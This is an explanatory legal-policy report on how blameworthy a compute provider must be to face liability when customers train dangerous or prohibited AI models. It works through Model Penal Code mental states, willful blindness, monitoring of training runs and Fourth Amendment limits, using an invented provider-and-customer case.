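# Culpability standards for compute providers whose customers train dangerous AI models

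## What does it mean to ask how blameworthy a compute provider must be?

A compute provider rents out the chips and data centres on which other companies train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, and many developers rent them because the infrastructure is so expensive to build. Suppose a customer uses rented chips to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The customer is the obvious party to hold responsible. Whether the law should also hold the provider responsible depends largely on what its staff wanted, knew, suspected or failed to notice.

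In law, this means asking which culpability standard applies. A culpability standard is the least blameworthy mental state that is enough for liability. Legislators and courts can set it high, so that a provider is liable only if its staff meant to help the customer's project, or low, so that carelessness is enough. A high standard can let a provider take money from a customer it distrusts without becoming liable, while a low one may make it liable for customers whose code and data it has never seen.

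### Who rents out the chips, and what the customer gets

The largest compute providers, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are general-purpose clouds such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle, which host websites and company databases alongside AI work. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) found in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how governments might regulate AI through compute providers, that the most advanced AI research happens at or with these companies. Specialised chip-rental firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda mainly sell access to AI chips, and one large contract can make up much of their revenue. Data-centre landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty rent out space, electricity and cooling, and tenants usually install their own machines.

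Some developers own their data centres, and others partner closely with cloud companies, as OpenAI did with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, when Heim and colleagues wrote. Their definition of a compute provider includes companies that supply chips to their own AI divisions, so that a developer cannot escape oversight by labelling its use internal. It excludes businesses that sell only access to finished models. Blame is easy to assign when a company trains on its own chips, because it is responsible as the trainer rather than for someone else's conduct.

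In the usual rental arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the provider reserves a block of chips, links them with a fast network and gives the customer remote control of them. The customer loads its own data and code and starts the training run, the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The provider maintains the machines and bills the customer.

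Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that the chips carry out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Most estimates of the total cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Under the European Union's AI Act, the total also includes everything the developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The same project can therefore exceed a legal threshold under one counting method and fall below it under another.

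### Dangerous runs and prohibited runs

A dangerous run is a training run whose model could cause mass harm, whether or not any law forbids it. A prohibited run is one that a law forbids, or allows only with a permit the customer lacks. The two overlap only in part. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that users changed to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it produced tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. Rules that cover only very large runs would miss a specialised model like this. But a company that trains a harmless translation model above a legal size limit and forgets to apply for a permit has carried out a prohibited run that is not dangerous.

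Policymakers trying to identify dangerous training runs have mostly used size, because a developer can estimate FLOP before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a much lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, also used 10²⁶. The EU AI Act uses 10²⁵. All of these attached duties to runs above the threshold, such as reporting to the government or testing the model, rather than banning them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, since compute tracks danger only roughly. Better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months, and techniques that developers apply after pre-training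 can match a fivefold increase in compute, in some cases more than twentyfold.

The difference between dangerous and prohibited matters because of accomplice liability, which is guilt for another person's crime because one helped or encouraged it. It requires that a crime took place, which lawyers call the underlying offence. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder, intending the burglary to succeed, is an accomplice to burglary, but would not be an accomplice if the borrower only did something foolhardy but legal with it. Similarly, a provider whose customer lawfully trains a dangerous model has not assisted a crime by supplying compute for that run, even if its staff understood and approved of what the customer was doing.

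The United States has no general federal crime of training a dangerous model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) credits the June 2026 executive order on advanced AI with creating the basic structure of an oversight regime, but criticises the administration for not making it mandatory. By October the government was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for models. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models the system covered.

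Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals in Congress on 4 December: the SAFE AI Act (still a discussion draft), the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, but would not necessarily prohibit any training run. The MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, requires approval before a company releases a model, so training without a licence would not in itself be a breach. The SAFE draft comes closer to prohibiting training runs, because it would let a federal centre limit the inputs companies use to develop frontier models. None of the three is law, and neither is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in which two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, propose a ban on superintelligence backed by prison terms.

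Narrower laws reach some customers. Someone who trains a model as a step towards making a biological weapon may be committing a weapons offence, though the offence concerns the weapon and the training run is evidence of it. The nearest thing to a federal prohibition on training runs themselves is an export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau presented it as a way to stop foreign customers getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips remotely (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to certain foreign companies. Those are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's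 headquarters, are in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a score of about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Whether the rule applies does not depend on how dangerous the resulting model is. For example, it can cover a Chinese firm's weather model but does not cover a dangerous model from a start-up in Texas.

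### Punishment, damages and fines

A compute provider may face a prosecutor, an injured person or a government agency, and each must prove different things. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and a conviction can mean fines for the company and prison for individuals. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that society mostly reserves criminal punishment for deliberate conduct, and that prosecutors usually must prove a more blameworthy mental state for someone who assisted a crime than for the person who committed it.

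An injured person who sues for money has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Ordinary carelessness is often enough if the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care and could have foreseen the harm. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* suggests that courts might count the size of a training run as evidence of foreseeability, since a model trained with more compute could foreseeably do more damage. The suit does not require a crime, but someone must have suffered harm, and either the customer or the provider must have committed a wrong.

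An agency can impose fines, refuse licences or order a company to stop. It usually acts before anyone has suffered harm, and many regulatory schemes let it fine a company without proving anything about the staff's state of mind.

In all three settings a provider may be held responsible for a customer's act or for a breach of its own duty. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to keep records of large customers, verify who they are and cut off those who break the rules. Executive Order 14110 had already moved in this direction, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule that would require American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and keep or report records on them. A provider that skips such a check breaches its own duty even if the customer is training a harmless weather model. Holding the provider liable for what a customer did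 requires proving that the customer did wrong and then connecting the provider to it. The export rule belongs with the provider's own duties, since whoever supplies the chips must get the licence.

A culpability standard can apply to either kind of liability. A legislature could punish a provider for every missing customer record, or only for records that staff knowingly failed to keep.

### The four mental states

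American lawyers mostly describe degrees of blame in the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures published in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Code has no legal force unless a legislature enacts it, and Congress never has. Still, England (2022), in *Stated Culpability Requirements*, judged that the culpability provisions had influenced American criminal law more than any other part of the Code. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the provisions were meant to get legislatures to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. Some legislatures adopted the definitions almost word for word, as the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* shows.

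Section 2.02 of the Code ranks the four kinds of culpability from most to least blameworthy. A person acts with *purpose* towards a result when they consciously aim to cause it. For a surrounding circumstance, such as a missing permit, it is enough that the person is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists.

*Knowledge*, unlike purpose, does not require wanting the outcome. A person knows of a circumstance if they are aware of it, and knows of a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. A seller who has no doubt what the buyer will do, but does not care, has knowledge without purpose.

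*Recklessness* is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The person realizes that the fact may be true, or that the harm may follow, and goes ahead anyway. The Code sets no percentage for the risk. The test is whether ignoring it was a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the reasons for acting and the circumstances the person knew about. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient has good reason to take a substantial risk, and so is not reckless.

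Prosecutors have charged companies under this standard. Just Security recounts how Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first. The jury acquitted Ford, which suggests how hard it can be to persuade jurors that a business decision was criminally reckless.

A person acts with *negligence* when they should have seen a substantial and unjustifiable risk but did not. Under the Code, the failure must again be a gross departure, this time from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil courts generally use the word more broadly, for any failure to take reasonable care, so a company may owe damages for negligence even if its conduct falls well short of criminal negligence.

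Proof of one of the four states also satisfies a requirement for any less blameworthy state. A provider that wanted the run to succeed therefore cannot defend itself against a charge of recklessness by arguing that it acted on purpose. If a criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default.

Strict liability goes further than negligence because it applies regardless of the person's mental state or how careful they were. A driver who exceeds the speed limit because of a broken speedometer still gets the fine. The Code limits strict liability to minor violations and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. New Hampshire likewise allows conviction for a "violation", the lowest grade of offence, without proof of any of the four mental states, but not for a misdemeanour or a felony.

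All of this fits an individual more easily than a company. The Code counts corporations as persons where relevant, but a corporation has no mind, so courts look to its employees. Under American federal law, employees' acts and knowledge within the scope of their jobs generally count as the company's if the employees were acting at least partly for its benefit.

### Harbor Compute and its customer

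An invented case makes the four states easier to compare. Harbor Compute, a specialised chip-rental firm, rents 50,000 H100-class chips for 90 days to Aster, a company a few months old with unclear owners. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the contract is worth about $216 million. Aster uses the chips to train one large model.

In this hypothetical, the law requires a permit for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, and Aster has none. The law resembles a real proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required developers of the largest models to have a safety plan and a permit. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the 50,000 chips at full speed would perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Large runs never reach that maximum, but at 40 per cent of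 it the total would still be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the permit threshold.

The contract, the chips and the model are the same in each of the following versions. Only the thoughts of Harbor's staff differ.

- **Purpose.** Harbor's chief executive has privately invested in Aster and wants the model finished before the permit office can look at it. Harbor delivers the chips early and lends Aster two engineers to keep the run going.
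- **Knowledge.** Over lunch, Aster's founder tells Harbor's account manager that the run will be well above the line and that Aster has not applied for a permit. The manager does not care whether the run succeeds, would as happily have rented the chips to a film studio, and signs.
- **Recklessness.** Nobody from Aster tells Harbor anything. A Harbor analyst estimates the size of the run, notices that Aster has twice ignored a question about its permit, and writes to the manager that there is perhaps one chance in three that it has none. The manager reads the note, thinks the estimate sounds about right, and signs.
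- **Negligence.** The question of a permit never crosses anyone's mind. The sales team handles the order like any other, although a reasonable provider would have asked about an order this large from a company this new.

If the law requires knowledge, Harbor is liable in the purpose and knowledge versions but not in the other two. If recklessness is enough, Harbor could also be liable because of the analyst's note, assuming a jury finds that one chance in three is a substantial risk and that 216 million dollars in rent didn't justify taking it. If negligence is enough, Harbor is liable in every version.

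In a fifth version of the case, Harbor asks for the permit, receives a skilful forgery, checks it as carefully as anyone could expect and believes it. Harbor is then liable only under a strict liability standard.

### A separate standard for each fact

The versions above mostly concern a single fact, the missing permit. A prosecutor under the invented law would also have to prove that Aster was training a model and that the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. A different law might add that the model was dangerous. Under the Code, each of these facts is a "material element" of the offence and has its own required mental state, so we have to ask separately for each one whether the standard is knowledge or recklessness. *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code*, a treatise chapter, calls this approach elemental.

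The dog-mauling case *People v. Knoller*, which Just Security also discusses, shows that a murder conviction can depend on which danger the defendant must have been aware of. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs that had threatened or attacked people and animals about thirty times. She ignored repeated warnings and walked them unmuzzled through a San Francisco apartment building until the dogs killed a neighbour. To find murder, the courts all required awareness of some danger, but they disagreed about which one. The trial judge thought Knoller had to know of a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal required only conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury. The California Supreme Court settled on awareness of endangering another person's life.

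Drafters of a compute law have the same choice to make, fact by fact. Here are two ways they might write an offence of supplying chips for a run without a permit:

| Fact to prove | Uniform draft | Mixed draft |
|---|---|---|
| The customer is training an AI model | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| The run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Knowledge | Recklessness |
| The customer has no permit | Knowledge | Negligence |
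| The model is dangerous | Not part of the offence | Not part of the offence |

Suppose Harbor's staff know that Aster is training a model and suspect that it will pass the threshold, but never think about permits. Harbor is not liable under the uniform draft, but it is liable under the mixed draft if a reasonable provider would have asked about permits. A newspaper could describe either draft as a "knowledge" standard, because both require knowledge of the training. Under the Code, a mental state that a statute mentions once, without distinguishing among the facts, applies to all of them unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. A legislature that writes "knowingly" at the front of the sentence therefore probably gets the uniform draft, even if it didn't intend to.

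The facts also differ in how firmly anyone at Harbor could know them. On the day of signing, Harbor's staff can calculate the maximum size of the run from Aster's order, but they may not know how much of that maximum Aster will get from its chips. If it got only a quarter, the total would be just under 10²⁶ and the run would not need a permit.

Staff who wrongly believe that Aster has a permit are mistaken about a fact, and that mistake defeats a charge that requires knowledge. If they don't know that the law requires a permit, they are mistaken about the law, which is normally no defence under the Code. The Code makes an exception for someone unaware of an enactment that the government has not published or otherwise made reasonably available. That exception is relevant while the federal framework that Conner describes is not public.

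It also matters when the provider learns the relevant facts. The export rule depends on what the supplier knows "at the time of the transaction", and it also covers later changes of use. If Harbor's manager learns about the permit on day 40, a law based only on what Harbor knew at signing would not cover the remaining 50 days of service.

A mental state requirement is hardest to apply to the model's danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes how early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored almost nothing on arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored, but either way a developer can fail to predict what a model will be able to do. If Aster's own engineers cannot be practically certain that their model will be dangerous, Harbor's sales staff cannot be either, so a law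 that required the provider to know of the danger would apply to almost no provider when it signs the contract.

Lowering the requirement to recklessness creates the opposite problem. Anyone who rents out 50,000 chips for training is aware of some risk that the result will be dangerous, so liability would depend almost entirely on whether a jury thought that risk substantial and unjustifiable. Applying the mental state requirement to the missing permit instead of the danger avoids both problems, but the law then doesn't cover a provider whose customer trains a dangerous model too small to need a permit.

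## What can a compute provider find out about a customer's training run?

In every version of the Harbor case, liability depended on what somebody at the company wanted, knew, suspected or overlooked. Staff can only know or suspect things based on the information they receive, and a compute provider receives detailed information about its machines, some about the customer and hardly any about the model.

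### What reaches a provider without special effort

Heim and colleagues listed the information providers collect about customers, drawing on privacy policies and conversations with large and small companies. Providers keep account details such as names, billing addresses, payment cards and the internet addresses from which users log in. For billing, they also track which chips the customer rented, how many and for how long. A customer can give false account details but can hardly falsify the billing records, which come from the provider's own systems.

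Providers also measure how much power the machines draw and how much data passes between them, for maintenance. Some take readings inside each machine, such as how busy the chips and their memory are. They can do all this without opening the customer's files. Providers do not normally collect the code, the training data or the settings of the run, and they design their services so that staff cannot easily inspect them. Harbor's engineers could watch 50,000 chips work at a steady pace for weeks without learning whether Aster's model predicts the weather or designs pathogens.

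How much providers use these records is less clear. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that studies national security, judged in June that providers probably collect some information about customers, particularly the largest ones. It called this "informal awareness" and considered it a poor substitute for structured checks and reports. Informal awareness can still be knowledge in the legal sense, but if an account manager understands what a customer is doing and never writes it down, a prosecutor would have difficulty proving that the manager knew.

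### Who the customer is

Identity verification means confirming that customers are who they say they are and, for companies, finding out who ultimately owns them. Heim and colleagues consider it feasible, mainly because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model. A provider can investigate each of these customers as thoroughly as a bank investigates a high-risk client, which may include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. The cost of such a report would be trivial on a $216 million contract.

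The check is weakest against customers who are determined to hide. They can lie, use stolen identity documents, set up shell companies or buy accounts that a provider has already verified (Lu 2025, *Compute Monitoring*, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology). But if Harbor investigates Aster and cannot find out who owns it, that failure is itself a red flag, a visible sign that a customer may be carrying out a prohibited or dangerous run.

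A provider can't tell from its machines whether a customer has a permit. Harbor has to ask Aster for the permit or, better, ask the office that issues it. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar step for reporting duties, in which the provider withholds the chips until the customer proves that it has notified the government.

### Whether the customer is training a model

Workload classification means inferring what kind of job a customer is running from its outward behaviour. The main task is distinguishing training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or produce text. The customer's order is itself a strong clue, because few customers other than developers of large models need tens of thousands of chips joined by a fast network.

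More precise methods rely on the physical pattern of training. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model, and exchange results before the next step. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as processing the data, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

Heim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found that classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) had reached 95 per cent accuracy in laboratory tests. They doubted that this was good enough, because researchers had mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate could be too high if a false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

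Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran a broader test in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They took nine standard readings every second, including power draw, temperature and memory use, from Nvidia chips during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as video rendering. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. When training was disguised, detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent in the hardest cases, but the classifier still caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training that used several chips at once.

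If training is rare, even a 3 per cent false-alarm rate can make a large share of a provider's flags wrong. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 jobs, of which 50 are training. It would flag about 49 of the 50, along with about 29 of the other 950, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong. Checking only customers with enough chips for a very large run would remove most of those false alarms, and repeating the measurement over several weeks would probably remove more. Rahman and Tajdari tested machines of at most eight chips, so their figures may not apply to Harbor's 50,000. Still, if Harbor's staff had seen both the order and a classifier's flag, they would struggle to persuade a jury that they did not know Aster was training a model.

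Hardware readings are only as trustworthy as the software that reports them. The provider controls that software in an ordinary rental, but a data-centre landlord whose tenants bring their own machines does not. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that whoever operates a machine can forge its readings or replay old ones. They instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy.

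A data-centre landlord is more likely to have a meter for the whole building than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to detect training from the building's total power use. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and lighter communication, so the building's power use rises and falls. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. However, all of the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar cycle also triggers the detector.

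The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers are getting more of a model's ability from fine-tuning and from extra computation during use, and training and inference may come to look alike from outside.

### How large the run is

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. A provider can make the simplest estimate from little more than the customer's bill. Harbor's 50,000 chips could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at full speed, so at 35 per cent of that speed Aster's run would use about 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

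Harbor can therefore tell from its billing records, without reading Aster's code, that Aster may cross the 10²⁶ threshold. At that rate, the run would cross it after about 66 of the 90 days.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and colleagues calculate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent of top speed, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. That implies a top speed of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, instead of the 10¹⁵ assumed for Harbor's chips. At the lower speed, Aster's run comes to 0.86 × 10²⁶ FLOP and needs no permit. Two competent analysts at Harbor could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same bill. Both would be aware of a risk that the run needed a permit, without knowing that it did.

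Harbor could narrow the gap by measuring how much computation Aster uses. Counters in the chips record how many instructions they carry out, and the traffic between a chip and its memory gives a second estimate. Even a precise total is only an upper limit on any one run, because Aster might be training several small models instead of one large one. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they are doing and then check the declaration against the measurements. A plausible but false declaration could also help Harbor in court, as evidence that Aster had deceived Harbor's staff.

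### What encryption and contracts hide

None of these checks shows whether a model is dangerous. Two customers can rent identical sets of chips for 90 days, and one can train a translation model while the other trains a model that gives expert help to someone planning a biological attack. To tell them apart, a provider would have to examine the training data or test the model. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers currently can't do this without direct access to the customer's code or data, and they consider such access unacceptable as a routine measure.

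Contracts usually rule out access to customers' content. According to Lu, Amazon promises not to use or open this content without consent, unless the law or a binding order requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no backdoors, which are deliberate ways around encryption. Google's terms are less explicit and let it process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. These promises leave some room for investigation. Amazon, for instance, bans illegal activity in its acceptable-use policy and reserves the right to investigate suspected violations.

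Encryption can prevent a provider from inspecting a customer's data even if it wants to. Microsoft and Amazon let customers hold their own keys, so the companies store data they cannot read. Chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, which leaves it exposed during the calculation. Confidential computing protects the data by running the calculation in a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot look into. Nvidia built this feature into the H100, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all sell some form of it.

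Confidential computing hides what a run contains, but the provider still knows how many chips it rented out and for how long. Selling confidential computing is ordinary business, but a provider that steered customers it had doubts about towards it might be accused of willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes highly probable. The same hardware could also let a developer prove to a regulator that it had run a particular safety test, or left a certain dataset out of training, without revealing anything else. Nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote.

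### Runs divided among several providers

People sometimes break a large payment into many small ones so that their bank won't report it to the government, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim warned in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that developers could do the same with compute. For example, if Aster divided its 1.36 × 10²⁶ FLOP equally between Harbor and a competitor, neither company would host a run above the threshold.

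Heim and colleagues are less worried about the most advanced models. Each new generation has needed roughly ten times the compute of the last, so a developer trying to stay under a threshold set just above existing models would have to find more than ten large providers. That reasoning does not apply to a run like Aster's, which is only slightly over the threshold.

Dividing a run has also become technically easier. Data centres that train one model together normally exchange results at every step, which requires very fast connections, but newer methods need far less communication. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the machines that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent traffic is hard for a provider to recognise as part of a larger run.

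A provider working alone can still look at how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, since a customer renting enough chips to reach the threshold in a few months deserves attention even if it leaves after six weeks. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving their clusters, so they may notice regular exchanges with machines elsewhere.

Providers need each other's records to detect a training run that a customer has divided among them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that providers could probably catch such runs. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host them, and that those companies verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator. They say such reporting is only partly in place. Their goal is also modest. They count it as a success if evasion stretches a run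 to three years or more, by which time the rest of the field will have moved on. Without shared records, Harbor could host half of a prohibited run and find nothing wrong in any of its checks, in which case it would be responsible only under strict liability.

### When monitoring becomes a government search

A legislature that considered this information insufficient might order providers to inspect their customers' files. In the United States, that would raise a constitutional problem, the main subject of Lu's article. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government, so a company that inspects customers' data for its own reasons does not violate it and can pass on what it finds to the authorities. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent and hold its search to the standards for a police search.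 If the search doesn't meet those standards, a court can exclude the evidence from the customer's trial.

The Supreme Court has given no clear test for when a company becomes a government agent, and the federal appeals courts use different ones. Three ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government. Two others find agency if the company performed a public function, or if the government compelled the search or cooperated with the company.

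Many of the cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), Google had automatically compared a customer's files with known images. The court held that Google was not a government agent because no statute compelled the comparison. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough for the court to reach the same conclusion.

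Lu concludes that a duty to report training runs the provider already knows about would not make it a government agent, and counts the Commerce Department's proposed know-your-customer rule as a duty of this kind. A duty to search training data or models probably would make it one. A court might not believe providers who said they were enforcing their own acceptable-use policies, because there is no public sign that the large providers examined the content of customers' models before any law required it.

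Without a warrant, the government may look again only at what a company has already seen. Two appeals courts have held that officials went too far by opening files that software had flagged but no employee had viewed, while two others have allowed it. If Harbor sent Aster's data to the government because a classifier flagged it, and nobody at Harbor had looked at it, the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

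Even a government agent's inspection counts as a search only if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people have no such expectation for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer buys, and the logs of its use, in the same way. Encrypted content has a stronger claim to protection. Lu sides with commentators who compare encrypting a file to locking a briefcase, and cites the Supreme Court's growing concern for digital privacy in cases about mobile phones. The law scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from translating a document. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

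In their terms of service, providers could ask customers to agree to searches. Courts disagree about whether accepting such terms counts as consent, and Lu doubts that the current terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google are explicit enough.

If the files are encrypted, the provider may need a backdoor to search them. Lu argues that forcing a company to write one violates the First Amendment, because it makes the company express a view of privacy that it rejects. Other scholars reply that such code is purely functional and therefore not speech. Apple and the FBI argued over this in 2016, after a judge ordered Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts resolved the question.

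A legislature can therefore require reports of a run's size and timing with little constitutional risk. Information about the model's abilities matters more but is much harder to obtain. For Harbor, the facts about Aster's run divide as follows.

| Fact | Can Harbor know it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and length of rental | Know, from billing records | None |
| Aster is training a model | Suspect from the order; come close to knowing from chip readings | Disguise; nobody has tested the method on clusters this large |
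| The run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP | Suspect from the bill; may know by measuring | Unknown speed; several smaller runs |
| Who owns Aster | Know or suspect, depending on the investigation | Shell companies and forged documents |
| Aster has no permit | Know if the permit office confirms it; otherwise suspect | Forgery; Harbor may not ask |
| Part of the run is taking place elsewhere | Suspect at most, from network traffic | Providers do not fully share records |
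| What data and code Aster is using | Not detect | Contracts, encryption and limits on compelled searches |
| The model will be dangerous | Not detect from the machines; suspect if Aster's staff let something slip | Size does not reveal purpose or ability |

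## When does a provider that avoids finding out count as knowing?

Harbor could find out whether Aster has a permit by sending one message to the permit office. If the law punishes only providers that know the permit is missing, Harbor's manager has a reason not to ask, because without an answer Harbor can keep the rent and truthfully deny knowing. Courts addressed this problem long ago in cases about smugglers and bankrupt debtors through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats people as knowing what they deliberately avoided confirming.

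### From *Jewell* to *Global-Tech*

The best-known American criminal case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell knew that the car had a secret compartment, which turned out to hold 110 pounds of marijuana. He testified that he had not known about the drugs, and there was evidence that this was true only because he had avoided finding out.

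The offence required Jewell to have brought in the drugs "knowingly". The trial judge told the jurors they could convict him even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority thought deliberate ignorance was as blameworthy as knowledge, and added that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain about.

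For the second point the majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The rule covers existing facts, such as a missing permit, but not future results, such as harm done by a finished model. It applies even if the person avoided nothing, so a Harbor manager who is nearly sure that Aster has no permit, but cannot check, knows it under the Code. Legislatures and agencies can define knowledge differently, as Congress and the Commerce Department have for export controls.

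Anthony Kennedy, then a Ninth Circuit judge, dissented in *Jewell*, objecting that the jury instruction did not mention high probability and made no exception for someone who sincerely believed the car was clean. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. Even if the child decides to take it home without learning what is inside, he is innocent unless he is aware that it very probably contains drugs. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, now meets both objections. It requires jurors to find that the defendant was aware of a high probability that the fact was true and deliberately avoided learning the truth, and it does not let them convict someone who was merely careless or foolish.

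The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. SEB, a French manufacturer, had an American patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one of SEB's fryers there and copied everything but its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha sold the copies to American companies that resold them. Liability for inducing others to infringe a patent requires knowledge, and SEB had no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of the patent before SEB sued one of the resellers.

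A lower court had held Pentalpha liable for deliberately disregarding a known risk that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court rejected that test by eight votes to one but upheld the verdict on another ground. It set two conditions for willful blindness:

1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

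Justice Alito explained that someone who meets both conditions can almost be said to have known the fact, while a reckless person is only aware of a risk. Pentalpha's president was named as an inventor on many American patents and knew that products made for foreign markets usually carry no American patent markings. The Court could think of no reason for not telling the lawyer about the copying except to be able to deny knowledge later.

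In the recklessness version of the Harbor case, the manager accepted the analyst's estimate of one chance in three and signed. Harbor was not willfully blind, because one in three may be a substantial risk but is hardly a high probability, and the manager did nothing to prevent anyone from learning more. If the estimate had been nine in ten and the manager had told the analyst to stop writing to Aster, a jury could find that Harbor met both conditions for willful blindness.

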